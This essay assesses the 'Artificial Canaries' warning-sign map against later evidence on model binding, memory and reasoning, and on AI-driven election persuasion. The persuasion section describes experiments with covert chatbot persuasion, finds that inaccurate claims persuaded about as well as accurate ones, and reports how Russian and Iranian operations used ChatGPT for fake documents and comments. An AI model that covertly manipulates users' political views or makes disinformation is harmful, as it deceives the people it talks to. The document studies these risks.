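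Models often already contain the information they need. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a vision model's activations contain about which features belong together. The activations for the separate patches of an image held nearly all of this information, but the single summary of the whole image held less than half. At least some binding errors may therefore come from how models use the information they have.

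Most of these experiments used small models, but GPT-5.5's failures at counting regions and loops suggest that the problem persists in much larger ones. Models bind well enough in text to have reached the variable binding milestone, but they have only partly reached disentanglement because they make mistakes with images.

### What counts as memory

Flexible memory is harder to judge because the definition covers several different things. The simplest is the prompt, which a model can use only while the text remains in its input. Models can now accept very long prompts, but they don't use all of the text equally well. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the maximum length it could accept.

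Retrieval lets a model search a separate store of text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They updated the model's answers about world leaders without retraining it, by replacing a 2016 index with one from 2018. Their system, published nine months before "Artificial Canaries", fits much of the definition of flexible memory.

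Assistants can also save notes. ChatGPT began keeping notes about users between conversations in 2024, and coding agents now routinely write files for their own later use. But the model has to reread these notes each time. Although a note can record that a customer dislikes phone calls, it is a poor substitute for the skill a salesperson picks up over a year of talking to customers.

Learning of that sort would normally mean changing the model's weights, and knowledge in the weights is surprisingly inflexible. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity, it was correct only 33% of the time. A model can answer in either direction when both names are in its prompt.

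The clearest overall scores come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compares models with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long prompts and retrieval hide this weakness without removing it. These workarounds can be enough when a job requires facts, but much less so when it requires skills, so flexible memory seems partly reached.

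### What memory was supposed to unlock

Continual learning has made the least progress. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material about a passage and then update its weights. It later answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the updates accumulated, the model did worse on earlier passages, the same forgetting that the interviewees complained about. In 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still worked through *TasteVal* with fixed weights.

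Models do better at revising their views within a conversation, though not reliably. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models given several boxes to track tend to work out what is in a box when someone asks, instead of keeping a running record. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identified components that update a pairing after two objects change places, but only for a single swap.

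*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared giving a model all its instructions at once with revealing them over several turns, which is closer to a real conversation. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were spread out, because models made early assumptions and failed to abandon them. This is evidence against AI having reached the milestones of reinterpretation and learning from dynamic data. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

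Cremer and Whittlestone suggested in 2020 that researchers could test whether better memory improves performance in brittle environments. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) came close to such a test by having models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules and then spiralled into irrelevant behaviour. These breakdowns were not clearly related to when the model's context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that a lack of memory caused them. Models have since become much better at long projects, though none met Epoch AI's standard for its own office work.

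Analogical reasoning improved much sooner. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their text-based tests. Lewis and Mitchell objected in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT models did much worse on altered versions, such as letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well. This was a good objection for the models of the time, but o3 has since beaten average people at the ARC puzzles, each of which has its own unfamiliar rule.

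### Beliefs, numbers and hidden objects

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, have followed a similar course. In a classic test, someone sees a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 could do this. When Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, the model still said the person expected chocolate.

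Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, guarded against such shortcuts by requiring models to solve eight versions of each task, including ones in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, also tested whether models could predict what a character would do. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy. GPT-4o recognised over 95% of the time that people in such stories didn't know about the problem, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only about half the time.

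The other unobservable that Cremer and Whittlestone name is number. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that small models miscount partly because they bind features badly, and that fixing the binding improves the counting. This is better evidence for the map than for the models' grasp of number, since it roughly matches the map's path from binding through concept formation to positing unobservables.

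Object permanence means representing objects as still existing when they are out of sight. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained a model, V-JEPA, to predict missing parts of videos. They then showed it pairs of clips, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In 98% of the pairs in one test set, its predictions were further off for the impossible clip. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) used more complex scenes, on which most models did little better than chance, while people were almost always right.

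Early results on causal reasoning depended heavily on the test. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 could identify which of two familiar things causes the other in 97% of cases, though it could have learned many of those answers from its training text. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin et al., 2023) used abstract variables instead, and the models tested performed close to chance. By 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing machine-learning experiments more efficiently than experts. This takes the ability described in the appendix, detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them, at a level well above an average adult's.

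### Did the canaries come first?

On the map, binding makes grammar, mathematics and memory more likely. Researchers detected this canary only after two of the abilities it was meant to signal had appeared. Feng and Steinhardt located binding in October 2023, when GPT-3 had been writing grammatical articles for three years and Minerva had already beaten a doctoral student at competition mathematics.

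Binding was probably there much earlier. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in some models far smaller than GPT-3, so GPT-3 very likely had them too. If so, binding arrived with grammar in the same training run, before "Artificial Canaries" was published. Researchers can use a canary inside a neural network as a warning only once they have the tools to look for it.

Even within a single training run, a model can learn a task before it develops binding. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models to complete ABA and ABB patterns. To test whether a model was using abstract roles, they altered the activation for the role and counted how often the answer switched to the other rule. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, models solved new examples, but only 5% of answers switched, compared with 95% when there were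 ten rules. Models trained on the less varied data developed the symbolic mechanism long after they had learned to do the task without it.

Li and Webb also found the same signs of symbolic processing in networks of different designs, including one without attention, the mechanism by which language models relate one word to another. The variety of the training data mattered most. This supports the optimists among Cremer's interviewees, although the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks. It also suggests a different explanation for why AI reached so many milestones at about the same time. More varied data and more computing power may have produced binding, grammar and mathematical skill together. The map contains only milestones, so it cannot show a common cause like this.

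The map's arrows from memory to other abilities held up less well. Retrieval worked in 2020, but models still had not reached continual learning years later. Models reached the level of students in analogical reasoning when they could handle only a few thousand words at a time and kept nothing afterwards. These are the two outcomes that would most clearly count against this part of the map.

Cremer and Whittlestone can defend their map, because its arrows mean only "makes more likely", not "must come first". Binding could have helped grammar even if the two appeared together, and Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that at least one kind of abstract reasoning does depend on symbol-like components. Retrieval may be the wrong kind of memory for continual learning, which better memory in the weights may still bring about. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the map much less useful as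 a warning system, because an arrow can be right about what an ability depends on without showing which ability will appear first.

### How near HLMI is

Current systems are much better than an average adult at mathematics, programming and most written work, but still worse at some kinds of visual perception and at learning a job over months. This unevenness makes GPT-5's score of 57% a poor guide to how much work is left. The score also predates the latest models, is measured against a well-educated adult, and gives each ability the same weight whether or not employers need it. HLMI may be very close or already here for jobs done entirely in text, with clear instructions and good notes, but it has not arrived for the broad range of economically relevant tasks in the definition.

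The amount of warning is therefore uncertain. If GPT-3 had binding, that canary appeared more than six years ago, but anyone waiting for direct evidence of it has had only three years' notice so far. There was no notice for mathematics. The date for flexible memory is unclear because the map doesn't specify how much memory is enough. Someone could have raised the alarm over retrieval in 2020 or over ChatGPT's notes in 2024, or could still be waiting.

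## Election manipulation, and whether the warnings were used

The other worked example in "Artificial Canaries" is a harm to society, the use of algorithms to manipulate voters. Cremer and Whittlestone asked what technical progress would make this cheaper or more effective, and supposed that AI's poor language skills were limiting it. AI has since overcome that limitation, but there is little sign so far that it has swung an election.

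### The supposed bottleneck

Manipulators were already using social bots, accounts run by software that poses as a person. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that people often leave a chat once they detect a bot, so the bot has little time to influence them. They expected better language processing to keep people talking and make manipulation cheaper. Their example of a canary was sentiment analysis, in which software judges whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude.

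Cremer and Whittlestone recommended identifying the real bottlenecks by interviewing practitioners, such as managers of online political campaigns and government organisations that run fake accounts. Experts in machine learning, developmental linguistics and evolutionary biology would then work together to map the milestones in language processing. They did neither, and instead assumed "for the purpose of this illustration" that language was the bottleneck, citing earlier work that made the idea plausible. If the assumption is wrong, that isn't evidence against consulting experts, because they hadn't consulted any.

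Sentiment analysis was a poor canary in any case, since Google's BERT model could classify about 95% of film-review sentences correctly on a standard test in 2018, three years before the paper. The broader ability to pass for a person took longer. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Five minutes is long enough for the kind of chat that Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind.

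Detection may also matter less than Cremer and Whittlestone supposed. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans. Telling them that AI had written a message about public policy made it no less persuasive than attributing it to a human expert, even though most of them believed the label. But the participants had agreed to read the message, whereas someone who spots a bot on social media can leave. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) also found that persuasive outreach felt like more of a threat to people's freedom in both the US and the UK, and made people in the UK less willing to take part.

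### Persuasion in experiments

Models now change people's minds better than expert humans do, once they have their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

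The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
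| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

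The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore want to reach voters shortly before they vote.

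Another team had models argue for one of the leading candidates in conversations with voters during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US trials, which involved about 2,300 people, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. This is much less than the shifts on policy issues, probably because people have firmer views about presidential candidates, but considerably more than campaigners usually see from video advertisements.

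The participants in all these experiments had agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

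Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. This is a good argument about chatbots that wait for a subject to come up, but a weaker one about a manipulator willing to raise it. The researchers also tested only one policy. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close election if the chatbot had hundreds of millions of users.

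### Persuasion in real campaigns

Cremer and Whittlestone expected better language processing to make manipulation cheaper, and it probably has. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted the cost of reaching voters as well as convincing them. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that they estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign but hardly transformative. Much of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people into the conversation, since the conversation itself costs very little. Newer models may have widened the gap. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026)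 tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 using chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations.

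These figures, from a single campaign, don't fit the supposed bottleneck. In Cremer and Whittlestone's example, people start talking to a bot and then lose interest. In this campaign, nearly everyone ignored the bot, but a fair share of those who answered continued the conversation. Some people may have ignored the texts because they suspected a bot, but better language can't help much if people don't reply at all.

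Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion should have shown up in the results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements are different from conversations with an AI. It does make a large hidden effect in the Republicans' favour less likely.

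Studies of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) have also found less than many people feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that about half were not meant to deceive. They thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Their sample includes only cases that somebody noticed, a problem for any study of covert manipulation.

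### The Russian and Iranian operations

The best-documented cases of covert manipulation come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Russian group working in Latin America and an Iranian group writing for foreign news sites. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the two groups worked.

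The Russians ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Those employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of its published research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and to script audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

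The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments. This was the closest either operation came to the social bots in Cremer and Whittlestone's example. Few people liked, viewed or answered the comments.

OpenAI rates such operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their original audience. The two campaigns received a 4 and a 5, OpenAI's first high-impact ratings (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The Russian operation got the 5, while OpenAI rated the Iranian comments separately from the articles and gave them just a 2 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Across the 30 operations OpenAI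 has exposed, those that placed stories in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

A story can spread widely enough to earn a high rating without changing anyone's mind or vote. OpenAI also warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, as one would expect in reports to a superior. OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and get caught.

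These cases suggest that operators are now limited more by access to an audience than by language. Those who got furthest reached people through news outlets, and although ChatGPT made their work easier, they still used fake institutions and real employees. Simon draws a similar conclusion from the experiments, arguing that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

AI has clearly reached the language canary, judged by the standard of an average adult. Tools for persuading voters have become cheaper or more effective, but there is no good evidence yet that anyone has used AI to manipulate an election successfully, although a successful covert campaign might leave little evidence. Whether the feared event has happened depends on which of these it means. Cremer and Whittlestone could count the warning as one of the false alarms they were willing to accept. But the interviews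 they recommended might have prevented it, since people who run such campaigns would probably have known how hard it is to get anyone to listen.

People already go to chatbots for information, so the companies that make them don't have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A map that started from the weaknesses of social bots would probably have left out this route to influence.

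### Whether anyone used the method

In a proper trial, a group of experts would draw the map and, ideally, the public would discuss one of its canaries. The 2024 reprint mentions no such trial, though it might not mention one run by someone else.

Cremer and Whittlestone had reason to think that public participation could work. They cited Taiwan's open consultations on complex technology policy and a review of 38 participatory exercises worldwide. They also acknowledged that such exercises are hard to compare because their goals differ, and that it is hard to make the results influence decisions in a representative democracy. Some consultations merely lend legitimacy to a technology its backers have already chosen. A canary would give participants a topic to discuss, but it would not solve any of these problems.

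Later in 2021, Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They proposed that governments build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how those systems affect society. Britain has since done some of this through its AI Security Institute, where several of Hackenburg's co-authors work. Hackenburg's team measured persuasion directly in its experiments, so it didn't need a theory about which earlier ability would lead to persuasion.

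AI developers have gone further in one respect, by tying warning signs to actions. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Such a threshold gives less notice than a canary is meant to, because it measures the dangerous ability itself, but the developer has said in advance what it will do.

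OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a threshold for persuasion and barred the release of any model that still scored "high" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would deal with the risk through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Cremer and Whittlestone had wanted the public to have a say in such decisions, but OpenAI could drop the threshold on its own.
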